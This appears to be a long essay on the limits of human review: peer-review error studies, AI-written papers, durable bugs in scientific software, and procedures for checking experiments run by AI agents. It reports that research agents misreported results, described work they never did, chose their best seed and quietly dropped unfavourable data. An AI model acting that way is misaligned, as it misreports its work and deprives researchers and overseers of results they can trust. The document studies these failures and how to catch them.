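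None of these studies measured the same people's skill before and after they began to delegate, so they do not test whether skill fades with delegation. The beginners who missed most of the silent defects may never have been better programmers.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring an effect of delegation. It found that people finished a first task more easily with a coding agent but understood the resulting code less well, and that the agent's help did not prepare them to extend the code without it. They resemble Bainbridge's operator, who has to take over without knowing the current state of the process. However, a programmer who doesn't understand one piece of code can still study it, unlike one who has lost the ability to read code.

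## How often people catch flaws in research papers

Reviewers missed most of the errors in research papers long before AI agents began writing papers. The best measurements come from medical journals, where researchers put known errors into a manuscript, sent it to the journal's usual reviewers and counted how many errors each reviewer mentioned.

### Planted errors in medical papers

Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who returned a report commented on an average of two of the weaknesses. None found more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*, an overview of research on reviewing. Some reviewers did not know they were in a study, so the result should be a fair guide to ordinary reviewing.

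In the same trial, neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor requiring reviewers to sign their reports changed how many weaknesses they found. Similarly, formal accountability made no significant difference to the airline pilots in the study by Mosier and colleagues.

A larger trial gave similar results. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) tested 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. Each reviewer received the same three papers during the study, each with nine major and five minor errors of method.

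| Test paper | Errors planted | Average found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee and colleagues | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | 9 major | 2.58 | 29% |
| Second paper | 9 major | 2.71 | 30% |
| Third paper | 9 major | 3.0 | 33% |

Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject it. Schroter and colleagues warn editors not to rely on reviewers to find most major errors, especially those concerning a study's context.

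Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, randomly assigned reviewers to a workshop, a self-taught package or no training. The two trained groups afterwards found an average of 3.14 and 2.96 major errors, against 2.13 for the untrained group, but this small advantage had disappeared six months later. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a 2023 review of ten trials, found only one that measured error detection, and rated its evidence as low-certainty. The lack of a lasting gain fits Bainbridge's view that classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice, although these trials did not compare the two.

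Reviewers can reach the right verdict on a bad paper and still miss most of what is wrong with it. In the 2004 results, 76% of the untrained reviewers recommended rejection, although they had found fewer than a quarter of the major errors. Suppose a reviewer has a 29% chance of finding any given major error, independently of the others. If a paper has nine major errors, the reviewer has a 95% chance of finding at least one. If it has only one, the reviewer has a 71% chance of missing it, and there is a 36% chance that three such reviewers will all miss it. An AI-run experiment that is sound except for one leaky data split is like the paper with one error.

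Nobody had automated these reviewers' own research, so a loss of skill caused by AI cannot explain why they caught so few flaws. If reviewers of AI-run experiments lost skill, they would catch even fewer.

### When two committees judge the same paper

Machine learning conferences do not expect reviewers to check everything. NeurIPS, one of the largest, tells them to examine a paper's core arguments but does not require them to verify every line. Its organisers have twice measured how consistent the resulting decisions are.

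In 2014 the NeurIPS conference sent a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees, which disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26% (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). When the conference repeated the experiment in 2021, the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23% (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). That year, if one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6% of the time.

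Judging by the 2021 figures, each committee accepted a little under a quarter of the papers. Two committees that picked the same share at random would have disagreed on about 35% of papers, compared with the actual 23%, so the real committees did better than chance but were still far from consistent. *The Review Lottery* (2026) obtained the same 23% from a simulation based on ICLR reviews from 2017 to 2025, with three reviewers per paper, which suggests that NeurIPS is not unusual.

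These experiments do not measure how often reviewers catch flaws, because reviewers also disagree about what is interesting. Cortes and Lawrence attribute about half of the variation in scores to subjective judgement. However, some of the disagreements in 2021 occurred because only one committee had noticed a serious problem. In four cases, one committee accepted a paper that the conference rejected because of a fatal flaw. Whether anyone noticed such a flaw depended partly on who read the paper.

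### Mistakes in published AI papers

Papers that pass review still contain many mistakes. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to count mistakes in 2,500 papers drawn at random from ICLR, NeurIPS and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. GPT-5 read each paper and listed objective mistakes, meaning those with a clear right answer, such as a wrong formula or a number in the text that contradicts a table. A second GPT-5 reviewer then removed false alarms and marked mistakes that might be substantive, meaning they could change some of the results or their interpretation, or confuse a typical reader in a way that was not obvious.

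The checker flagged at least one mistake in 99% of papers and an average of 4.66 per paper. Just over half of the mistakes were in formulas or proofs. The checker marked at least one mistake as potentially substantive in 24% of the ICLR papers, 31% of the NeurIPS papers and 36% of the journal papers. The average per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. It also rose when the checker read only the first ten pages, so longer papers don't fully explain the increase.

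Members of the team examined 316 mistakes that the checker had flagged in 60 papers. They confirmed 263 of them, or 83%, and judged 86 to be substantive. The checker had marked 76 of the confirmed mistakes as substantive, and people agreed about 62 of these. The team was judging its own tool, and it had picked the 60 papers from those with at least one potentially substantive mistake, so the 83% may not hold for other papers.

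The checker found 60% of the 90 mistakes that Bianchi and colleagues planted in copies of five papers they had helped write. If it finds 60% of all mistakes and 83% of its flags are correct, the true average would be about 6.5 mistakes per paper. This is a rough estimate, since natural mistakes may be easier or harder to find than planted ones.

The checker flagged one paper that gave the size of a public dataset as 30 million pairs and reported training on the first 15 million. The dataset has about 0.3 million pairs. Anyone who had worked with it would probably have noticed the error, but other readers could easily miss it. Another paper had a proof with an error that is also easy to miss. The proof showed that two networks of nodes had the same pooled summary and concluded that their end nodes must be the same, which does not follow.

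Bianchi and colleagues cannot tell how many of these mistakes the original reviewers saw. A reviewer may have noticed a wrong cross-reference and not mentioned it, or the authors may have ignored a reviewer's comment. The count also leaves out most flaws that make an experiment wrong even though it looks right. The team told the checker not to comment on experimental design, and it read only the PDF, so it could have found no mistakes in a paper with leakage or a badly tuned baseline.

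### AI-written papers under blind review

Yamada and colleagues submitted three papers written by The AI Scientist-v2 to an ICLR workshop in 2025. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review were AI-generated, but not which ones. One of the three was accepted, with scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10 that ranked it in the top 45%. The workshop accepted about 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference.

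The team judged the paper more harshly in its original report on the system, *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025). It gave the paper 5 out of 10 by workshop standards and 4 by main-conference standards, and criticised its overconfident interpretation. When the team checked the code, it found that the overlap between the training and test data was 57%.

The overlap could undermine the paper's finding that its penalty did not help the network with new combinations. If the network had already seen many of the test expressions, it could answer them from memory, so a penalty that did help with new combinations would have raised its test score less.

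A paper by Zochi, a system from Intology, later appeared in the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology. People helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

These acceptances are weak evidence of how good a system's papers usually are. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* points out that an agent can produce papers cheaply, and a developer can submit many and announce only the successes. If each paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted 20 would have an 88% chance of at least one success. Yamada and colleagues disclosed all three of their submissions, but they had chosen them by hand from a larger set.

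### Agents' papers graded by people who had studied the same question

In the same study, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues used an alternative to blind review that they call a shadow evaluation. People who had worked on a question for months graded an agent's attempt at it as they would grade a conference submission. Their findings were not yet public, so the agent could not look them up.

The questions came from two papers that human teams had submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One paper was about how far people can control personas, the characters that language models can take on. The other was about detecting changes in a prediction model's input data that make its predictions less reliable. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and additional credit for running experiments.

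The human researchers rejected both of the agents' papers.

| Criterion | Personas | Detecting changed data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired broken computing environments and supplied code to reproduce every result. Their initial hypotheses resembled those of the human teams. But they tested these hypotheses on small datasets, often artificial or hand-picked, and gave them up within hours when the results were poor. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of open exploration but stopped after five.

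The resulting papers drew conclusions their evidence could not support. In the project on changed data, the agent tried a few signals from inside the prediction model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap" and compared it to proving a general claim by example. Nguyen also recognised that parts of the paper repeated published work. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who reviewed the personas paper, objected to traits that seemed hand-picked and to a measure that might be circular.

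Kirgis and colleagues also read the agents' logs and code, and found no sign that the final papers hid or misrepresented experiments. Subordinate agents misreported results five times, but the coordinating agent caught each case. The main flaws were therefore in the reasoning and the choice of experiments, which a knowledgeable reader could find from the paper. The evaluation did not test whether the same reviewers would catch a silent flaw in the code behind a convincing paper.

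Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they disclose this as a possible bias. However, the verdicts were not borderline. Both papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

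Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have since replaced. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the project on changed data with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same failures, although this agent did find a dataset in which the change had occurred naturally. They planned further runs with more papers and newer models, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5.

*Into the Unknown* (2026) reports a larger test, from October 2026, in which agents also did badly. Scientists at US national laboratories each proposed an unpublished follow-up to their own work and listed the conditions a good paper on it would have to meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 papers met all the conditions. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), an AI model, GPT-6-Astra, graded the papers instead of the scientists, making four passes over each one.

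In that test, 114 of the papers (84%) failed a research integrity check, compared with none of the final papers that Kirgis and colleagues examined. The papers failed most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. The difference between the two results may come from the agents, the tasks or the strictness of the AI judge. The judge had each agent's full working directory, which conference reviewers usually lack.

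### What months on the same problem add

Unlike an ordinary conference reviewer, even one who works in the right field, Nguyen and Africa had recently done the same task by hand. The agents began with ideas much like those of Nguyen's and Africa's teams, so the two were well placed to judge whether an agent had given up on an idea too soon or had tested it on data that could not show whether it worked. Bainbridge thought a monitor needs this kind of hands-on experience.

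The study supports her argument only in part. AI reviewers that had never worked on either problem raised many of the same objections. One also called the persona traits "hand-picked", for example. But they listed the fatal problems alongside many small ones and mostly returned a "weak reject". The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. The human experts seem to have been better at judging which problems mattered. Kirgis and colleagues did not send the papers to ordinary blind reviewers, so they did not measure how much the months of work improved anyone's review.

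If that experience does matter, delegation will make it scarce. Researchers hand a question to an agent to avoid spending months on it themselves, and the person who then reviews the answer will know the problem less well than Nguyen and Africa did. A laboratory could keep some reviewers with that experience by having people answer a sample of the questions by hand before they grade the agents' attempts, but this would take a lot of time. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers partly because the grading alone took experts days, and the human research behind each paper had taken months.

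## Errors in trusted scientific software that lasted for years

Nguyen and Africa had months of hands-on experience with the questions they judged, but such experience does not reliably expose silent flaws. Several faulty calculations have lasted for years in software that specialists write and use every day, most of them in code that people wrote before AI agents existed.

### Brain scans with nothing to find

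Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records activity in small cubes of the brain called voxels. Researchers often look for clusters of neighbouring voxels that respond to a task. Some clusters appear by chance, so the software calculates how large a cluster must be to count as a finding. This threshold is usually meant to ensure that, when there is no real effect, at most 5% of analyses report one.

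Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015), in *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, measured the false-positive rates of the three most common fMRI packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI. They took scans of 396 healthy people at rest, analysed them as if the people had been doing a task, and compared randomly drawn groups, so any effect the software reported was false. They ran 1.92 million analyses. With a lenient rule for which voxels can join a cluster, up to 60% of analyses reported a false cluster.

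During these tests the team found a 15-year-old bug in 3dClustSim, the AFNI program that sets the minimum cluster size. The program generates random noise, smooths it to resemble a scan, rescales it, and counts how often clusters of each size appear. Smoothing weakens the noise near the edge of the image, which distorted the rescaling and left too few clusters there. The program therefore underestimated how often large clusters arise by chance. In one example, the corrected program required clusters to be 15% larger, but a researcher who saw only the old threshold had no reason to think it was too low.

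AFNI's developers fixed the fault in May 2015. Eklund and colleagues expected the fix to lower AFNI's rate of false positives, especially for heavily smoothed scans. But SPM and FSL, which did not have the fault, could also report far too many false clusters. All three packages relied on assumptions about how similar neighbouring voxels are, and those assumptions do not hold for real scans. Because scans were expensive, researchers had mostly tested the methods on simulated data, which cannot expose a wrong assumption if the simulation makes the same one. Eklund and colleagues could run their test only after laboratories began to share real scans.

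The team's best-known paper on the subject, *Cluster failure* (2016), mistakenly implied that the problem affected all 40,000 published fMRI studies. Nichols regretted that number in *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), on the NISOx blog, and made a rough estimate of how many papers were affected. About 80% of the papers contained original data, 59% of those corrected for the number of tests, 79% of those tested clusters, and 24% of those used the lenient rule or an even looser one. Multiplying 40,000 by these percentages gives about 3,500 papers. *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) put the number at about 2,500 out of 23,000. Strong effects in those papers would probably survive a better analysis, but so few laboratories archived their data that nobody can check most of the results.

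These estimates count papers that used the lenient rule in any package, so they do not show how many papers the AFNI fault affected. A post on Stanford's reproducibility site describes a growing number of papers that did most of their analysis in FSL or SPM but used the AFNI program for this one step. The post suggests that the fault itself attracted users, because correcting too little produced more findings and so gave "better results".

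### A mirror-image protein

In 2001 Geoffrey Chang's laboratory at the Scripps Research Institute published the first structure of MsbA, a bacterial protein that carries molecules across the cell membrane. The team used X-ray crystallography, which works out the positions of atoms from how a crystal scatters X-rays. A program written in the laboratory switched some of the data, which reversed a sign in the calculation and produced a mirror image of the correct arrangement.

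Gawrylewski's *Retractions unsettle structural bio* reports that Chang used the same software and the first structure to help with four more studies, published up to 2005. Chang retracted all five papers after other researchers had cited them 729 times. He had completely trusted the program's reading of the data. "I didn't question it then," he said.

Some experts questioned the structure. Biochemical experiments had pointed to a different arrangement, and Christopher Higgins, who studied the same family of proteins, said his group "knew it was wrong, but couldn't prove why". Nobody else had an image of a whole protein of this kind to compare it with. The published structures also carried so much authority that some scientists could not publish results that contradicted them. In September 2006 Roger Dawson and Kasper Locher published a detailed structure of a related protein, which exposed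 the error.

The software fault may not fully explain the wrong structure. Jeffrey (2009), in *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA*, used test data and the published structures to investigate how such a mistake could occur, and attributes the wrong structure to methodological errors. The low resolution of the first structure should also have been a warning.

### A script that depended on the computer

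Chemists identify molecules partly by nuclear magnetic resonance, which gives a signal for each atom of certain elements. The signal's position, called its chemical shift, depends on the atom's surroundings. Chemists choose between possible structures by calculating the shifts each would produce and comparing them with the measured shifts. In 2014 Willoughby, Jansma and Hoye published scripts that automate part of this calculation.

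A flexible molecule takes several shapes, and its shift is an average weighted toward the low-energy ones. The scripts therefore have to match each shape's energy with its calculated shifts, which are in a different file. On operating systems that do not sort files by name, the scripts could match one shape's energy with another's shifts.

Suppose a molecule has two shapes with shifts of 3.0 and 4.0 parts per million (ppm), and spends 80% of its time in the first. The correct average is 0.8 × 3.0 + 0.2 × 4.0 = 3.2 ppm. If the script swaps the shapes' energies, it also swaps their weights, and the result is 3.8 ppm. Any pairing of the files gives an average between the lowest and highest shifts, so a wrong average still looks reasonable.

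Chemistry World reports that Philip Williams's team at the University of Hawai'i at Mānoa discovered the fault while trying to identify a compound from cyanobacteria. The compound had eight possible forms that are hard to tell apart by this method. The team noticed that the script gave the correct shift on Windows 10 and a slightly different one on Linux. ChemistryViews reports that they then tested the script on four systems and got wrong results on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, and on one of two versions of macOS.

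More than 150 papers had cited the scripts by 2019, though not all of them will have used the code. The errors in Williams's case were below 1 ppm, but they could be larger for other molecules. Papers rarely state which operating system their authors used, so readers usually cannot tell which results are affected.

### A fault that scientists knew about

Microsoft Excel converts some gene names to dates, such as SEPT2 to "2-Sep" and MARCH1 to "1-Mar" (Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta, 2016, *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*). Researchers had described the problem in 2004, but Ziemann and colleagues were still finding it in new papers twelve years later. A later study, *Gene name errors*, found that Excel converted 1,544 gene names imported from many species.

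According to *Gene Updater*, a paper about a correction tool, roughly 50 to 100 articles a month still contained such errors in 2022. The paper's quick way to find them is to sort the column of gene names, which puts the converted ones at the top as numbers. Anyone can do this, so the errors persisted because people did not look. Geneticists eventually renamed the vulnerable human and mouse genes, which protects even researchers who never check.

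### Faults in machine learning software

A fault that became widely known in 2021 affected programs that train models on images. These programs often crop or flip each image at random to give the model more variety, and divide the work among several processes. When programmers combined two popular libraries, PyTorch and NumPy, in a common way, every process started with a copy of the same random number generator, so they all made the same "random" changes. Training still ran normally, and a programmer would notice the repetition only by printing the random numbers or comparing the altered images.

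A more recent case involves research on teaching language models to reason. Developers commonly do this in two stages, starting with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions, followed by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems and is rewarded for correct answers. Several papers in 2025 and 2026 proposed mixing the two stages and reported better results in mathematics. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) found that faults in shared software had weakened the baselines in many of these papers.

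The more damaging fault was in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models. When a batch of examples is too large for a graphics processor's memory, the software splits it into micro-batches. For each one, it calculates a gradient, which specifies how to change the model's internal numbers to reduce its error. It then adds up the gradients and updates the model once. To save more memory, users can have the computer's main processor make the update, which requires copying the gradients to it. After a change in September 2024, DeepSpeed copied only the first micro-batch's gradient. With eight micro-batches, the model would learn from only an eighth of the examples, but it would still learn, and the program would not crash.

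The other fault was in how software averages the model's error over a batch. Suppose one micro-batch has 10 tokens (words or parts of words) with an average error of 2.0, and another has 90 tokens with an average error of 1.0. The correct average is (10 × 2.0 + 90 × 1.0) / 100 = 1.1. The faulty code averaged the two averages and got 1.5, because it gave each token in the short micro-batch nine times as much weight as each token in the long one.

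The code came from an earlier stage of training, in which every micro-batch has the same number of tokens and both calculations give the same answer. It became wrong when developers reused it for texts of different lengths. Developers at Unsloth and Hugging Face described this gradient accumulation error and published fixes in October 2024. But Limozin and colleagues, writing in 2026, report that the training framework verl did not correct it until November 2025 and that two other frameworks, OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory, still had it.

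They trained the same model with each fault fixed separately and then with both fixed, and compared the results with those from training in verl, which does not use DeepSpeed.

| Software used for supervised fine-tuning | Average score on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both faults | 48.3 |
| Averaging fixed | 49.1 |
| DeepSpeed fault fixed | 53.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 |
| verl | 53.8 |

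The mixed methods were built in verl, so the DeepSpeed fault weakened only the baselines. With a correct first stage, the standard two-stage recipe averaged 57.0 on mathematics, compared with 53.2 for the best mixed method. One mixed method still scored higher on tests outside mathematics, 62.5 to the two-stage recipe's 59.9.

Software faults do not explain every weak baseline. The baseline for that same mixed method had a learning rate one-tenth of what the others used. When Limozin and colleagues reproduced those settings, the average score fell from 53.8 to 48.3, about as large a drop as the two software faults had caused. Two other teams had not published enough detail to confirm that they used the faulty code.

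Earlier teams reported that Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model from Meta, could not follow the full instructions they gave another model, so they gave it simpler ones. After correct fine-tuning, it followed the full instructions without difficulty. The teams seem to have mistaken an effect of poor training for a limit of the model.

Leading conferences had accepted several of the papers with weak baselines. Limozin and his colleagues found the faults through work he did for a master's thesis. He had less experience than many of the people who missed them, but he had trained the same model in two independent frameworks and could see that the results differed.

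### Why experts missed them

In most of these cases, nobody knew what the right answer should look like. The chemists used the scripts because they did not know their molecule's structure, and nobody had previously produced an image of a whole protein like Chang's. The DeepSpeed fault made gradients unusually small, but a researcher would have needed to compare them with those from a correct run to know that.

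Researchers also trusted results because others had used them. One team working on mixed methods took its baseline figures from an earlier paper. Another gave few details of its fine-tuning, writing only that it had "endeavored to follow previous works as closely as possible". When several papers agree because they share a baseline, their agreement isn't evidence that the baseline is right.

The people who wrote the programs missed the faults too. AFNI's developers had a faulty program for 15 years, and Chang's error came from his own laboratory's code. This is evidence against the objection that researchers missed the faults only because they had handed the calculation to software, which would make these cases early examples of the problem Bainbridge described.

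We can't tell from these cases how often experts miss such faults, because the cases are known for having lasted so long. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (Yu, 2025) examines 308 faults that developers had resolved in DeepSpeed and two similar frameworks, so people do find many of them, though nobody can count the silent faults that remain. The paper also reports that developers struggle with faults whose symptoms are far removed from their cause, and that reproducing a fault can take substantial resources.

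Even so, experienced researchers can overlook an error for years, and medical reviewers in the trials found a third or less of the planted errors. These results suggest that human review was not very reliable even before AI agents. A laboratory that replaces it with an imperfect alternative may therefore lose less reliability than it expects.

Hands-on skill seems to have mattered more for finding the cause of an error than for noticing a problem in everyday use. Eklund had helped write an fMRI package, and Nichols had spent most of his career comparing statistical methods for brain imaging. Williams's team corrected the chemistry scripts, and Limozin and colleagues wrote the fix that DeepSpeed's developers adopted. If researchers stop writing code, fewer of them will be able to rebuild a calculation they suspect is wrong.

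### Which of these checks an agent can perform

Agents can now do much of this rebuilding, because most of the work that exposed these faults consisted of writing and running code.

| Fault | How long it lasted | What exposed it | Can an agent do this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFNI cluster sizes | 15 years | Tests on real scans with no true effect | Yes, if suitable scans are available |
| Mirror-image protein | 5 years | Another laboratory's structure | It can compare structures, but someone must supply the new measurement |
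| Chemistry scripts | 5 years | A run on another operating system | Yes |
| Gene names | Still common 18 years after the first report | A search for dates among the names | Yes |
| DeepSpeed gradients | About a year and a half | The same training in another framework | Yes, with enough computing power |

Agents also make it easier to run these checks when no one suspects an error. Few chemists would run a working script on a second operating system just in case, but an agent could do it for every script in a project. Whether anyone routinely asks for such checks depends on the laboratory's procedures.

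An agent's second version of a calculation may not be independent of the first. If the agent rewrites a training script but still imports DeepSpeed, a bug in DeepSpeed will make both versions wrong in the same way, so they will agree. The agent may also repeat a common mistake from public code, such as the faulty average, much as Trehan and Chopra's agents kept returning to outdated libraries. Anyone who requests an independent check therefore needs to know which parts the two versions share.

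Agents cannot obtain a new physical measurement by writing code. Higgins had to wait five years for one that could settle his doubts about Chang's protein. This is less of a problem in machine learning, because most of the evidence comes from computation that an agent can repeat.

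## Procedures that replace expert intuition in checking experiments

Because experts have seen many scores on similar tasks, they often suspect an error when a score is unusually high, even before they know where the error is. Written procedures can help someone without that experience find the same error, because a person or a program applies them to every result, whether or not it looks odd.

Suppose an agent trains a classifier to recognise malignant skin lesions in photographs. The agent reports an accuracy of 91.0% on 1,000 test photographs, half of them malignant, compared with 84.0% for the baseline. A researcher in the field might immediately doubt a seven-point gain. The invented figures below show how a reviewer without that intuition could discover that almost none of the gain is real.

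### Checks on the data and labels

A duplicate check looks for items that appear in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. The reviewer first decides what counts as an item, such as a photograph, a lesion or a patient, then compares identifiers and searches for near-copies. Comparing files is not enough because, as Meiklejohn points out in *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door* (2026), the same concert may exist as a download, a stream capture and an MP3, which are all different files. In the lesion example, 200 of the test photographs show lesions that also appear in the training data, but comparing only files would miss them because no two files match. The new method gets 99% of these 200 right and 89% of the other test photographs.

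Label shuffling removes any real connection between the photographs and their labels, so a sound experiment should then score at chance. *PRAISE* (2026), a guide for scientists who reuse published models, recommends shuffling the training labels and retraining when a score is higher than expected. The retrained model's AUC, a common measure on which 1 is perfect, should be close to 0.5.

Retraining alone can miss a leak in an earlier step. Korkmaz (2026), in *bioLeak*, simulated three measurements from each of 40 subjects and gave the model predictors that were mostly noise. The model had an AUC of 0.54 on new subjects. Korkmaz then added a column with the share of each subject's measurements labeled "case". The AUC rose to 0.92, although the split was still correct.

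If a reviewer shuffles the labels after this column is built, the column no longer matches them, so the AUC falls to about 0.5 and the leak goes unnoticed. Shuffling first and then rebuilding the column lets each shuffled label contribute to its own predictor. The expected AUC is then about 0.81 with equal numbers of cases and controls, which exposes the leak. The reviewer therefore has to shuffle the labels of the whole dataset and then repeat every later step, including feature selection and tuning.

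In the lesion example, retraining on shuffled labels gives an accuracy of 50%, but 20 full repeats average 58%. The agent's script had used the test labels to choose image features for the new method, the same mistake as in the textbook demonstration with random data. After the reviewer fixes the script, the full repeats average 50%.

Repeating the analysis on shuffled data can also correct for the agent's freedom to choose among models. In *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026), repeating model selection after each shuffle raised the score that only 5% of shuffles exceeded from 0.676 to 0.715. A reviewer who skipped that step would find a real score of 0.70 convincing, although it falls below the corrected threshold. The estimate is imprecise because it comes from 23 shuffles.

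Shuffling labels also misses some errors. If every photograph gets its own random label, two photographs of the same lesion will often have different labels, so memorising the lesion no longer helps and the check misses duplicates. Giving all photographs of a lesion the same shuffled label fixes this. Shuffling can also miss a misleading cue. Suppose doctors tend to place a ruler beside lesions they already suspect, and the model has learned to recognise rulers. Shuffling breaks the link between rulers and labels, so the experiment passes the check.

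A known-answer test runs the code on a problem whose correct result the reviewer can calculate. For example, the reviewer flips 20% of the test labels at random. A model that was right 86% of the time should now score 0.86 × 0.8 + 0.14 × 0.2, or 71.6%. The script reports 72%, so it passes. A script that read an outdated copy of the labels would still have reported 86% and failed. The test can't reveal a fault that the artificial problem doesn't trigger, which is why simulated brain scans did not expose the errors in fMRI software.

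### Checks on the comparison

An equal tuning budget gives the baseline as many trials as the new method, and both are tuned only on validation data. The agent in the example had tried 60 configurations for its own method and one for the baseline. When the baseline also gets 60 trials, the remaining gain shrinks by more than half. The comparison can still be unfair, because a method with ten settings to adjust needs more trials than a method with two, and 60 trials help little if the best learning rate lies outside the range searched. Tuning also cannot fully compensate for a bug in the baseline's software.

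Next, the reviewer trains each method with ten seeds and calculates an interval for the difference between the averages. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of s, and each method has n seeds, the standard error of the difference is

s × √(2/n).

With a standard deviation of 0.5 points and 10 seeds per group, the standard error of the difference between the averages is 0.22 points. The averages differ by 0.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.2 to 1.2. The agent had reported the result from its best seed.

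This interval covers only the variation between seeds. The test set now has 800 lesions, and a different 800 would give a different result. If the two models disagree on 8% of lesions, the choice of test lesions adds an uncertainty of about two points in either direction, so the gain could be zero or negative. More seeds will not fix a bad split either. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) explains that repetition can make a score stable while it still measures the wrong thing. In its example, 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people provide only 30 independent units for a claim about new people.

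A frozen plan records the hypothesis, data, exclusions, main metric and analysis before the first result, in a file that nobody can change afterwards. The reviewer compares this plan with what the agent did. In the example, the agent dropped 40 blurred photographs after seeing early results, and its method does worse on them than the baseline. The comparison exposes such changes, but it doesn't fix a bad plan, and it works only if the reviewer can see what actually ran.

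In a reimplementation, a second person or agent writes the program from the method's description without seeing the original code. A large difference in scores suggests that the code doesn't match the description or that the description leaves something out. The two versions will still get similar scores if the method itself is flawed, or if both use the same faulty library or leaky data.

Finally, the system keeps some held-out data where the agent cannot read it, and uses it to score one finished version of each method. This prevents the agent from tuning its method to that data. Withholding the data does not help if copies of the held-out examples are already in the training data. Once the score influences a later version, the data no longer provides independent evidence about that version, although Meiklejohn notes that it may still be useful for an unrelated question.

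| After this step | New method | Baseline | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's report | 91.0% | 84.0% | 7.0 |
| Remove duplicate lesions | 89.0% | 82.5% | 6.5 |
| Repair feature selection | 86.0% | 82.5% | 3.5 |
| Pass known-answer test | 86.0% | 82.5% | 3.5 |
| Tune the baseline equally | 86.0% | 84.5% | 1.5 |
| Average ten seeds | 85.3% | 84.6% | 0.7 |
| Restore blurred photographs | 84.9% | 84.5% | 0.4 |
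| Reimplement the method | 84.8% | 84.5% | 0.3 |
| Open 1,000 locked lesions | 84.2% | 84.1% | 0.1 |

The reviewer opens the locked data last because they can be used for this purpose only once. If the reviewer had opened them first, the leaks would not have inflated the score, but the new method would probably still have beaten an untuned baseline.

The sequence takes about 100 extra training runs: 20 for the shuffled labels, 60 for the baseline's tuning and 20 for the seeds. At five minutes a run, an agent could finish them in a little over eight hours. If each run takes a week, a laboratory will have to choose which checks to skip.

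### Evidence that procedures work

Several of these checks have exposed real faults. Using a second training framework revealed the weak baselines caused by DeepSpeed, and analyzing scans with no true effect revealed false findings in brain imaging. These cases show that the checks can work, but not how often they do. No trial appears to have randomly assigned machine learning researchers to use these procedures and then counted the remaining errors.

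Reimplementation has the broadest record. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which Raff tried to reproduce 255 papers by writing their algorithms from scratch and succeeded with about 63%. Raff counted a paper as reproduced only if at least 75% of its claims held, according to *Position* (2026). A failure does not necessarily mean the original result was wrong, since even a careful programmer can fail when a paper's description is vague.

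Researchers have studied checklists more closely, but mostly to see whether authors report more, not whether their experiments are correct. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) examined a checklist that NLP conferences introduced in 2020. Eight of its ten items appeared more often in papers accepted afterwards than in 50 papers from 2018. But Dodge and colleagues had checked the 2018 papers by hand for an earlier study, while the figures for the newer papers came from authors' own answers, which can be too generous. At NeurIPS 2019, 38.8% of submissions claimed to provide code, but the share fell to 27.7% when at least one reviewer checked.

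Reporting may also have improved without checklists. Coakley and colleagues used language models to examine papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share of experimental papers that provided code rose from 13% to 69%. The team also compared how quickly the reporting of seven kinds of information improved each year at each conference, before and after the conference introduced a checklist or similar guideline. Only 15 of the 35 rates were higher afterwards, about what chance would produce. The clearest increase was in the rate for descriptions of computer hardware, which would not help a reader find a leak.

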